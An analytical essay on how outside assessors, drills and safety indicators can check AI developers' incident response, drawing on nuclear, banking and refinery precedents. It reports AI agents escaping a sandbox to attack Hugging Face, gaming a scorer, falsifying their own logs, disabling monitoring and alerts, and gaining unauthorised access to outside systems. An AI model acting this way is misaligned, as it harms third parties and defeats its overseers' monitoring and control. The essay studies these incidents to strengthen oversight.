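| OpenAI, METR | Did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward)? | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings after redaction of confidential information |
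| OpenAI, Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour after training? | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Own report, but nothing about models in internal use only |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training? | Models and training runs | Publishes lessons, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The clearest account of such terms is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce staff will have six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI approves each staff member in advance and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's, but it will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. That list could be informative, especially if OpenAI refused something an assessor obviously needed. Transluce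 can also take a dispute to the OpenAI Foundation board committee that oversees safety, which will receive the full, unredacted report.

Under the terms quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The same rule would matter a lot at Birch. Suppose the night engineer tells an assessor that nobody reads the alarm mailbox. Without the mail logs, the assessor would have to ask Birch to confirm an embarrassing fact about itself. If Birch declined, she may report that, which is better than silence, but readers would not know what it had declined to confirm. There is some reason for the rule, since the PCAOB doesn't accept staff statements alone either, but the PCAOB's remedy is for the auditor to gather more evidence.

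OpenAI had also published principles for assessors in September. They include giving the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible if publication would help an attacker. But by the time the report on Birch came out, someone would be reading the mailbox, so the assessor would need to record how long it had gone unread.

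### Who checks the promises

In most of these engagements, assessors examine whether models misbehave and whether the developer's tests or monitors would detect it, not whether the company follows its safety framework.

Anthropic asks its evaluators to check its promises. In the statement quoted by The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, it wrote that they can "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments" and follow the decisions behind a model's development and release. METR has a similar remit, with the right to publish on Anthropic's practices and incidents. Neither arrangement guarantees that anyone will test a particular promise. Anthropic said in September that the details were "still being worked out", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

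None of OpenAI's four assessors has the job of checking whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out. Transluce may come closest with a follow-on assessment that it and OpenAI intend to hold in early 2027. That assessment would include information on how test results influence release decisions.

OpenAI nevertheless presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That may well be right, since stress-testing a monitoring system is an assessment of a control, even if the assessor never finds out whether the company uses the control as its framework requires. The programme is harder to reconcile with Altman's September promise of "employee-like access".

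### Narrow access and its defenders

Critics of OpenAI's programme focus on whom the assessors may talk to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to speak to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff write to one another. OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An engineer therefore could not discuss a neglected alarm with Apollo in any detail without OpenAI knowing about the conversation.

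Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed sharpened the criticism. All had worked closely with METR on its investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. According to thezvi, they apparently lost their jobs over how they shared information with outside collaborators, and he expects the dismissals to discourage others from talking to assessors. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. Another, Tomek Korbak, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

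People who have just been fired are not neutral witnesses, and outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI had good grounds for firing them. The effect on other employees may be much the same either way, because an engineer who does not know exactly what could get them fired will probably avoid anything close to it.

OpenAI has replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, defended the access as deep and focused on the tools most relevant to the questions at hand.

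AI companies also worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, and METR works with several competing developers. METR's *Updates* records that attackers stole a key to public models earlier in 2026 and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

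Anthropic has the same competitors as OpenAI and the same lack of standards, which it acknowledged in September. It dealt with them by withholding a few things from METR, such as customer data, legal advice and the architecture of its models, and by separating the embedded team from METR's other staff. So OpenAI's reasons justify withholding some information from an assessor, but not requiring her to get permission to talk to an engineer. Anthropic's arrangement is still very new, and it may look less generous once METR asks for something Anthropic is reluctant to provide.

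A narrow scope also gives assessors more time for each question. Apollo will have six people for four months to examine four specific claims about OpenAI's models, while METR has six people for all the risks at Anthropic. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, predicted that METR's team would spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents. He thinks six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Krell's own industry sells security testing, but he is right that having access to everything does not mean having time to read it. Apollo's design seems better for finding out whether a known danger is under control, while METR's gives assessors a chance of finding problems that nobody thought to ask about.

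The question an assessor investigates matters as much as its breadth, and OpenAI made the final decision on what METR would investigate. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour by OpenAI's models, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. Mother Jones objects that a company under investigation should not decide what the investigators look at. If Birch can choose the subject, it can offer an assessor its excellent training records.

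### First results

OpenAI had tried a smaller arrangement before it announced the programme. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. OpenAI gave the researchers access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and could not take their OpenAI-issued devices off the premises. They found several weaknesses that OpenAI had not known about. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but CNA reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

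This is good evidence for the value of inside access, since two people found in three weeks what the company's own staff had missed. It is only moderate evidence of OpenAI's capacity. Inviting testers and repairing what they find suggest that it can adapt, but an assessor would have to repeat the tests to know whether the repairs worked. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not disclose where it had done so. They expect this to change in future evaluations.

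Most results from Anthropic are still reviews of arguments that the company wrote itself. METR published two more of these on 20 October and 5 November, each covering a section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. By 5 November, it had not listed any assessment of whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, which is unsurprising because METR's team had moved into the company only three weeks earlier.

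### Who pays the assessor

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. METR uses its own funds. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs.

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wanted evaluators, at a minimum, not to be owned or controlled by frontier AI companies, not to do other significant business with them, and not to receive any reward that depends on the findings.

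A fixed fee from Anthropic could satisfy the condition about rewards. The condition about other business is harder for Accenture to meet, because it earns money by helping companies and governments deploy AI. A harsh report on a leading developer's models could make Accenture's clients more hesitant to use them. Faculty had also worked with several large AI developers before Accenture bought it, according to ChannelNews' *Anthropic et Accenture vont investir 2 milliards de dollars dans l’évaluation*. Anthropic regards Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage, because its staff know how businesses use AI. Commercial ties can bring useful experience and still create a conflict of interest, which is why financial auditors have to follow rules about what else they may sell to a client.

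thezvi relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's engagement looks a lot like contract work.

Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt that METR is independent, because it has ties to people who work at Anthropic or have invested in it. According to METR, neither AI companies nor their executives give it money. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. This makes METR hard to influence by offering or withholding money, but it does not address the complaint about personal connections.

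### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that an auditor's incentives change her findings comes from audits of factory pollution in Gujarat, India. Many plants there had to choose and pay an outside auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's environmental regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years.

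Researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. Plants in one group kept choosing and paying their auditors. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians measured some of the same chimneys again soon after the auditors' visits, a procedure known as back-checking. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to the accuracy of their readings.

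Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but back-checks showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The new system also led plants to reduce their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average (a fifth of the typical spread between plants), and the heaviest polluters made most of the reduction.

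The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so comparing the groups cannot show how much each change contributed. For AI, central payment is the easiest to copy. It resembles the pooled funding that Anthropic favours, and at AAL-3 Brundage and colleagues would require money from a source other than the auditee. Random assignment would be harder, since few organisations can examine a frontier model and they specialise in different things. A central body could still choose at random among those qualified for a particular job, so that no developer could choose a lenient one.

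Plants in Gujarat had power over their auditors mainly because they paid them. An AI developer can also refuse to give an assessor access. METR took no payment from the four companies in its pilot, but it needed their cooperation, so it offered to let them withdraw without disclosing it. Paying METR from a central fund would not have removed that need. A legal duty to admit auditors might, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

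Back-checking works best for facts that two people can measure separately. Suppose an assessor reports that Alder tested 25 models before anyone used them. A second assessor could check a sample of the same models in the server logs and compare the dates, and the first would be more careful if she knew this might happen. If she reports instead that Alder was right to release a model, a colleague who disagrees may only have judged differently, because nobody has yet set a standard for that decision comparable to the legal limit on a chimney's emissions.

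## Drills and unannounced tests

Two people can also independently time how fast a team answers an alarm, if one goes off while they are watching. A drill ensures that one does. It is a demonstration of capacity in which the people who would respond to a real emergency handle a realistic problem, and an outside scorer compares their response with a standard set beforehand. The result means much less without these conditions, because Alder could send its four best engineers instead of whoever is on duty, or decide afterwards that 90 minutes was a good time.

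In a discussion exercise, often called a tabletop, staff meet to describe what they would do. Birch's staff would all explain, correctly, that alarms go to the incident mailbox. A model evaluation measures what a model can or will do, regardless of who is at work that night. A test of one safeguard, such as trying to send a harmless file past a network block, shows whether the block works but not whether anybody reads the warning. Companies have good reasons to do all of these, and a tabletop is a sensible way to find gaps in a plan before waking people up to try it.

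A drill can be very simple. *Emergency Exercise Management and Assessment* (2024), a procedure from the South African electricity company Eskom, describes a "touch-the-wall" drill, in which standby staff get a message outside working hours and must drive to their emergency post within a set time. In a separate telephone test, staff have 15 minutes to ring a number, Eskom calls those who don't, and everyone must be reachable within 35 minutes. Neither exercise shows whether staff could handle an emergency, but a similar test of Birch's alarm would reveal the problem with the mailbox within 15 minutes.

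### How American nuclear plants score drills

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives each nuclear plant a score for how its staff respond to drills and real emergencies. Staff have to classify how serious the emergency is, notify the state or local authorities and, in the worst cases, recommend whether the public should evacuate or shelter. Each required classification, notification or recommendation counts as an "opportunity". The score is the percentage of opportunities in the previous two years that staff handled accurately and on time.

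The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, publishes the detailed rules. Under Revision 7 of its *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), staff generally had 15 minutes for each step. They could not use that time to repair the fault to avoid declaring an emergency. If an evaluator prompted them, they failed the opportunity. The plant had to name the scored drills in advance and could not drop an opportunity just because it had gone badly.

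NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance* states that Revision 8 replaced these rules in January 2025. Revision 8 includes later rulings on this indicator, such as one on automated notifications, so some details have changed. The formula and thresholds are still in force in NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), which took effect the same day. In April 2026, the four pending proposals in NRC's *FAQ/Whitepaper Log* (2026) all concerned other indicators.

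A score of 90 per cent or more is Green, and the plant corrects its own mistakes under routine inspection. Below 90 it is White, and the NRC supervises the corrections more closely. Below 70 it is Yellow, and the NRC has to get involved in the corrections. The scale has no Red band because the NRC thinks inspectors should judge performance that bad.

The NRC estimated that a plant with one reactor has about 60 opportunities a year, or 120 in two years. If its staff get 13 of them wrong, the score is:

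107 / 120 × 100 = 89.2, which is White

If the plant then holds extra drills with 20 opportunities, and staff handle them all correctly before any older results expire, the score becomes:

127 / 140 × 100 = 90.7, which is Green

Some NRC staff worried that plants could improve their scores by running extra drills. The agency eventually decided this was an advantage, because it wanted plants to practise more when they were doing badly. That is reasonable as long as the extra drills are as hard as the ones the plant's staff failed.

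A bigger weakness for AI is that an average can hide one very bad drill. Revision 7 counted each wrong classification of an emergency as a single failure, even though the later steps depended on it. A plant whose crew wrongly classified all three emergencies in a full-scale drill would still have scored about 97 per cent if it made no other mistakes in two years. An AI developer should therefore publish its worst result as well as its average.

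The 90 per cent threshold is also less scientific than it looks. NRC staff read inspection reports on exercises from 1994 to 1997, assumed ten opportunities in each, and counted a success wherever inspectors had not reported a problem. This gave 51 failures in 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of 96 per cent. They subtracted a "standard deviation" of 9.7 points, which they had calculated as the square root of the success rate, and rounded the result up to 90. The NRC concedes that this was not rigorous. If failures are independent, the usual formula for a plant with 120 opportunities gives a much smaller figure:

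√(0.964 × 0.036 / 120) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 points

A plant of average skill would then almost never fall below 90 by bad luck, so a White score is a fairly clear sign of trouble. But a plant could be well below average and stay Green.

The score could also be misleading if a plant sent the same few people every year and coached them through what the NRC calls "dress rehearsals". The NRC therefore uses a second indicator, the percentage of key emergency staff who have taken part in a drill or real event in the previous two years. A plant needs 80 per cent to be rated Green. A similar rule at Alder would have made the company test the colleagues of the engineer who handled 26 of its 30 alarms.

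The NRC also considered an indicator for training but rejected it because "completion does not necessarily ensure performance". It saw promise in testing whether plants could call in their emergency staff, but plants' programmes differed too much and no rule required such tests.

The weakest part of the NRC's scheme is its outside scoring. Plants score their own drills, while NRC inspectors watch exercises and judge whether the plant's critique is sound. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the NRC will now inspect drill evaluation every two years instead of every year. Several White results will also no longer combine to move a plant into a stricter category of supervision. After the current three-year cycle, plants will run their own mock attacks to test their security, with the NRC observing.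 The agency made these changes after reviewing plants' performance since 2000. AI developers have no comparable record to justify letting them score themselves.

### Attacks the defenders do not expect

Staff who know about a drill will be watching for the problem, so an announced drill cannot show whether they would have noticed it on an ordinary day. Financial regulators deal with this by arranging realistic cyberattacks on banks. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out how testers imitate real attackers on a bank's live systems. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) explains that European law requires significant banks to undergo such tests at least every three years.

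The defenders do not know that the attack is a test, according to Qualysec, a company that sells security testing. A small control team inside the bank knows about the test, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) makes this team responsible for managing any escalation. The guidance also requires a way for the team to learn what the defenders are doing.

Afterwards, the defenders write a report with a timeline, their findings and the underlying causes. They also go through the attack with the testers, a step that became compulsory in 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA RTS*. The weaknesses they identify go into a repair plan. Comparing the two sides' records shows how long the organisation took to notice the attack. If the testers got into a bank on 3 March and its defenders first noticed something on 24 March,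 detection took three weeks, even if the bank's policy requires continuous monitoring.

Britain's version is CBEST. Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests of banks, insurers and other financial firms. Some firms had tuned their monitoring poorly and were less able to detect the simulated attack in its early stages. The firms also rated their own threat intelligence (how well they collect and use information about attackers), and their scores exceeded their targets in every category. The Bank took these scores as a sign of well-established processes for detecting threats. The results are consistent, since a firm can know a lot about attackers and still have badly tuned alarms, but the self-assessments alone would have given a more favourable impression.

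The Bank counted 469 successful tactics across the 13 tests but did not publish how many failed, so readers cannot tell what share succeeded. It also combined the firms' results, so a customer cannot learn how her own bank did. A commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* objects that the tests are "limited point in time assessments" and wants firms to combine them with automated testing throughout the year. The Bank advises firms to check that their repairs work in operation and reduce their exposure, instead of only recording that the repairs were made.

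### A night drill at Alder

Alder could combine the nuclear plants' fixed standard with the banks' secrecy. An outside assessor and two of Alder's managers choose a night in October and don't tell the incident team. In the drill, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on Alder's systems by itself, is supposed to tidy up test data but starts opening another department's personnel records. The "agent" is really a simple script, and the records are invented. The script also starts a second copy of itself so the assessor can see whether anyone looks for one.

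An automatic report reaches the incident team at 2:10 a.m. The assessor measures all four times from then:

| Step | The clock stops when | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A person opens the report | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Reach authority | Someone who may order a stop answers | 20 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Stop the agent | Every copy has stopped | 60 minutes | 83 minutes |
| Notify | The department that owns the records knows | 120 minutes | 110 minutes |

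The engineer on duty opens the report at 2:16. He has the access rights to stop the agent but thinks he needs a manager's approval, because the agent belongs to the research team. The first manager on his list has changed her number, and the second answers at 2:51. At 3:05 he stops the agent and records the incident as contained. He then checks the logs, finds the second copy and stops it at 3:33.

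If the team had scored itself, it might have reported a pass at 55 minutes. The assessor knew about the second copy, so she knew the drill had failed. The table also shows that the engineer spent 35 minutes waiting for permission. If he had been free to act alone and had worked at the same speed, he would have stopped both copies in 48 minutes. Alder needs a clearer rule and a correct telephone number. Another training course would probably not have helped.

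After making these repairs, Alder should repeat the drill on a different night with a different engineer. One success would show that the team can meet the target, but not that it does so reliably. Even 12 monthly drills without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent, by the formula auditors use for samples.

### Finding a weakness and repairing it quickly

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, two government bodies that test AI systems, examined several versions of the classifiers that Anthropic uses to detect attempts to get around its models' restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found a range of vulnerabilities before and after release. Anthropic reports that it patched some of them. In one case it restructured its safeguards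 to deal with a whole class of attacks instead of blocking a single example.

This is good evidence that outsiders found real weaknesses, and some evidence that Anthropic can adapt. It doesn't show how fast Anthropic can fix them, because the company gives no dates for the discoveries or the patches. It also doesn't show whether staff would notice an attacker. Anthropic had given the testers unprotected models, internal documents and direct access to classifier scores, and spoke to them daily during critical phases. That arrangement is well suited to finding weaknesses, but nobody at Anthropic had to detect an attack.

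To demonstrate speed, a developer could publish three dates for each weakness: when it learned of the problem, when it made the repair, and when an outsider tried to exploit the weakness again and failed. If those dates were 3, 5 and 19 March, the repair took two days, but nobody outside the company knew that it worked until 16 days after the developer learned of the problem. The third date was missing for the flaws that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring.

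The list would also have to include unrepaired weaknesses. Otherwise, a developer that fixed nine weaknesses in two days each but had left another open for 100 days could truthfully report an average repair time of two days.

### Rehearsal, cost and danger

Teams that practise for a drill may learn to pass it without learning to do the job. But the NRC is fairly relaxed about practice, and a team that has rehearsed cutting off an agent will probably do it faster in a real emergency. Surprise drills are still useful, though they conflict with the rule that a plant must name its scored drills in advance. Alder could follow that rule and still surprise the team by having the assessor keep a sealed list of drill dates that the team cannot see or change.

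Narrow scenarios are harder to fix. The NRC requires an eight-year cycle of exercises that includes a hostile attack on the plant, but someone has to imagine each scenario first. The indicator is also narrow. It covers classifying, notifying and recommending, but not whether staff bring the reactor under control. A 2023 draft industry proposal, hosted by the NRC, would score that as well, including whether staff improvise repairs when the written procedure doesn't work. An assessor at Alder could do something similar by disabling the off switch specified for engineers in the response plan. She would learn more about how well the team adapts than she would from another drill that the plan covers.

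Full-scale tests are the hardest to run often because they take months to prepare and occupy some of the company's best people. A call-out drill only interrupts a few people's sleep. Alder could hold a call-out drill every month and a full test every year or two, and put extra resources into whatever the monthly drills revealed.

A live test can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. An engineer at Alder might shut down a service that a hospital relies on, or ignore a real alarm because he thinks it is part of the drill. The team should treat every alarm as real, and the assessor should be able to end the drill at once. She should also use a script instead of a real model, since a model can act outside the limits of the test. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

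But Alder's staff took 83 minutes to stop a script that did not hide or resist, and a capable model might take much longer. Alder could study how a real model behaves when someone tries to stop it, but it could do so safely only in a sealed environment, where the engineers would know they were in an experiment.

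## Judging by results when disasters are rare

The way engineers cope with a real incident is better evidence than any drill, because the model is real and nobody has warned them. One could go further and judge developers only by what happens. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, came close to this in September 2025, after he and his counterpart in Delaware had written to OpenAI about the deaths of people who had used ChatGPT. His office was interested in the outcome, and on the method of making the chatbot safer he said, "We leave it to them for the how," according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025).

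### The argument for outcomes

The case for this approach has three premises:

1. Safety work exists for its results and has no value without them.
2. A company can produce the outputs of safety work without the results.
3. Outsiders can observe the results in time to act on them, and can trace them to the company responsible.

If all three are true, an assessor can look at what happened instead of reading policies. The second is clearly true of Birch, which has a course, a plan and an alarm that nobody hears.

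A developer that runs a one-in-ten risk of disaster and gets lucky has not delivered safety, even though it did no harm. Delivering safety means keeping the risk low, and the absence of an accident is only evidence that the risk was low.

The quality of that evidence depends on how often accidents happen. If a chatbot gives thousands of people bad medical advice every week, its developer can count the cases, change the model and count again. The third premise is reasonable for frequent harms like this, but it fails for catastrophes, which are rare.

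Suppose five developers each go two years without a catastrophe, which makes ten developer-years. If catastrophes happen independently and at a constant rate of r per developer per year, the chance of seeing none in that time is e^(−10r). That chance falls to 5 per cent when:

e^(−10r) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) / 10 ≈ 0.30

This is the auditors' formula for a clean sample, applied to years instead of cases. At 95 per cent confidence, ten developer-years without a catastrophe are compatible with a rate of up to 0.3 a year for each developer, or three catastrophes every two years among the five. To rule out a rate above one per developer every 100 years, the five would need about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, which would take 60 years. The rate would also have to stay constant throughout, although the models change every few months.

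A catastrophe would not establish the underlying rate either. One catastrophe in ten developer-years is compatible with any rate from about one every 400 developer-years to slightly more than one every two developer-years.

Comparing companies is no easier. Suppose Birch's true rate is 0.2 catastrophes a year and Alder's is 0.05. There is a 61 per cent chance that neither has a catastrophe in the next two years, and their records would then look identical even though Birch is four times as dangerous. There is also a 6 per cent chance that only Alder has one.

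Tracing a result to a company can also be difficult. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI publicly said its own models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. ITPro attributes incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to "misconfigurations" by the same outside testing firm, Irregular. Bad results at three developers may therefore come from one faulty supplier, though each developer chose that supplier and could have checked its work.

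### The injury rates at Texas City

Disasters are too rare to count, so the obvious alternative is to count a more common event that leads up to them. BP counted a common event, but it chose the wrong one.

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. A gauge showed the wrong level, and a high-level alarm did not sound. The liquid overflowed, its vapour ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 170.

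In January 2007, an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had judged process safety (the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions) at its American refineries mainly by personal-injury rates. Managers had wrongly taken improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable, and the panel concluded that this had made it significantly harder for BP to see the risk.

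Most personal injuries come from falls, cuts and strained backs. A refinery can prevent many of these with handrails and gloves while its gauges and alarms go unrepaired. The injury rates were therefore a good measure of protection against common injuries, but not of whether the gauges and alarms worked. An AI developer would repeat BP's mistake if it tracked offensive replies from its chatbot, saw them fall by a third, and concluded that it could contain an agent. The reduction would be a real improvement, but the staff and software that produced it may have nothing to do with containment.

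### Indicators in pairs

The UK's Health and Safety Executive addressed this problem in HSG254, *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide it wrote with the chemical industry. The guide advises companies to choose the few safeguards that matter most for preventing a major accident and to give each one a leading and a lagging indicator.

The lagging indicator is the number of times the safeguard failed, whether or not anybody was hurt. For the hoses at a chemical store, this might be the number of leaks, and the leading indicator might be the share of hoses that meet their specification when an engineer inspects them. A store may go 50 years without an explosion but have several leaks a year, so its managers can find out in months whether something is wrong.

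Alder could build such a pair for its alarm, which is supposed to bring someone to stop any agent that exceeds its permissions within an hour:

| | Leading indicator | Lagging indicator |
|---|---|---|
| What Alder counts | Harmless test signals, sent at random times, that a person opens within ten minutes | Unauthorised actions that the alarm missed, or that lasted more than an hour |
| What it divides by | All the test signals it sent | Hours of agent activity |
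| When it investigates | Below 95 per cent in a month | After any case |
| Result in June | 97 of 100 | 3 in a million hours |

The leading indicator was good in June, but a review of old logs found three unauthorised actions that had set off no alarm. All three took place on research computers where Alder had never sent a test signal. The 97 per cent figure was accurate for the computers it covered. Alder should start testing the others and expect the figure to fall.

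The opposite combination is harder to interpret. If staff opened only 60 of the 100 signals and Alder found no missed actions, it may have been lucky, or it may not have searched the logs, in which case the count of zero is uninformative.

Both indicators still depend on the assumption that failures of this safeguard could contribute to a disaster. BP would have made the same assumption about injuries, so Alder should be able to describe, step by step, how a missed alarm could lead to serious harm.

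### How long OpenAI took

Hugging Face's attackers were agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. For an assessor, the attack is also a measurement of four things: how long the developer took to notice (detection), to work out who or what was responsible (attribution), to stop the activity (containment) and to tell the people affected (notification). OpenAI published a technical report in August with unusually detailed dates:

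| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Monitoring raises an alert; staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that a shared internal service is compromised, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service |
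| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Monitoring raises an alert at 12:03; staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link to Hugging Face and tells the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a remaining version of the model |

Detection took eight days, counting from the first access to Hugging Face's production systems to the alert on 19 July. This understates the delay, because later activity inside OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert, and staff did not at first connect it with Hugging Face.

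However, people at OpenAI had seen agents behaving similarly about 54 days before the July alert. This information did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response, who in early July did not understand that the agents were communicating through a message board, or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

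The failure on 27 June was different from Birch's. Somebody read the alert and correctly identified the test that had caused it. According to California's later lawsuit, as summarised in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), OpenAI took the activity for part of the test. That is an easy mistake, since hacking is expected in a hacking test. A faster alarm would not have helped, but a rule about when to stop a test might have. OpenAI has since promised such rules and clearer authority to pause or end a test.

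Attribution took about a day from the July alert, with help from Hugging Face, which had found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face the day it found the link. That was quick, but the break-in had begun nine days earlier.

Containment started five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and created an administrator account. The end of containment is harder to date. OpenAI had blocked new runs of the test by 20 July and reported by 23 July that all work with that family of models had stopped, but it then found another version, which it shut down on 29 July. "Under six hours" and "ten days" are both defensible answers to how long containment took. To avoid this ambiguity, Alder's drill stopped the clock only when every copy had stopped.

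OpenAI brought the rebuilt service online early on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it about 47 hours later. Three attempts to reach outside addresses had failed on the first day, so a quick check would have suggested that the repair had worked.

OpenAI points out that it had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. When it later ran the automatic reviewer from its products on records of the incident, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions. That result is relevant to customers of those products, but for Hugging Face it showed only that OpenAI had a safeguard that might have helped and had not been running it where the agents were.

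### What METR could confirm

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside check on this account. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to learn how an automatic scorer would grade them, often so they could cheat on an impossible task.

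METR did not check the response times. OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, so the investigation stopped six days before the alert that led to containment. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were also out of scope, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. An assessor can therefore be fairly confident about what the agents did, but must rely on OpenAI's account of how quickly its staff reacted. Several dates in that account embarrass OpenAI, which makes them more believable than flattering dates would be.

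METR also found that some agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, which refinery equipment cannot do. About 7 per cent of the records METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. In October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*. A month without alerts could therefore mean that nothing happened or that an agent turned the alerts off. Alder's indicators should use records that its agents cannot alter. Its test signals would also help, because they would stop arriving if the monitoring failed.

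### Access, discovery and disclosure

For most incidents, far fewer dates are available. An OpenAI model gained access to Australia's Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, and the government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. Those dates don't establish when OpenAI noticed the access. If it noticed on 20 June, its monitoring worked well but it then said nothing for 82 days, and it would need a stricter duty to report. It would instead need better monitoring if it missed the access for 83 days, noticed on 9 September and told the government the next day.

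Anthropic's announcement on 30 July of three break-ins during tests also leaves unclear when the company found out about them. The tests went back to April, so the earliest break-in may have gone undisclosed for three to four months.

| Incident | Access to discovery | Discovery to notification | Access to notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 9 days |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | Unknown | Unknown | 84 days |
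| Anthropic's tests | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

News reports often blur the distinction between discovering an incident and disclosing it. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, two of which it rated "critical". Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company "did not discover or disclose them until months later".

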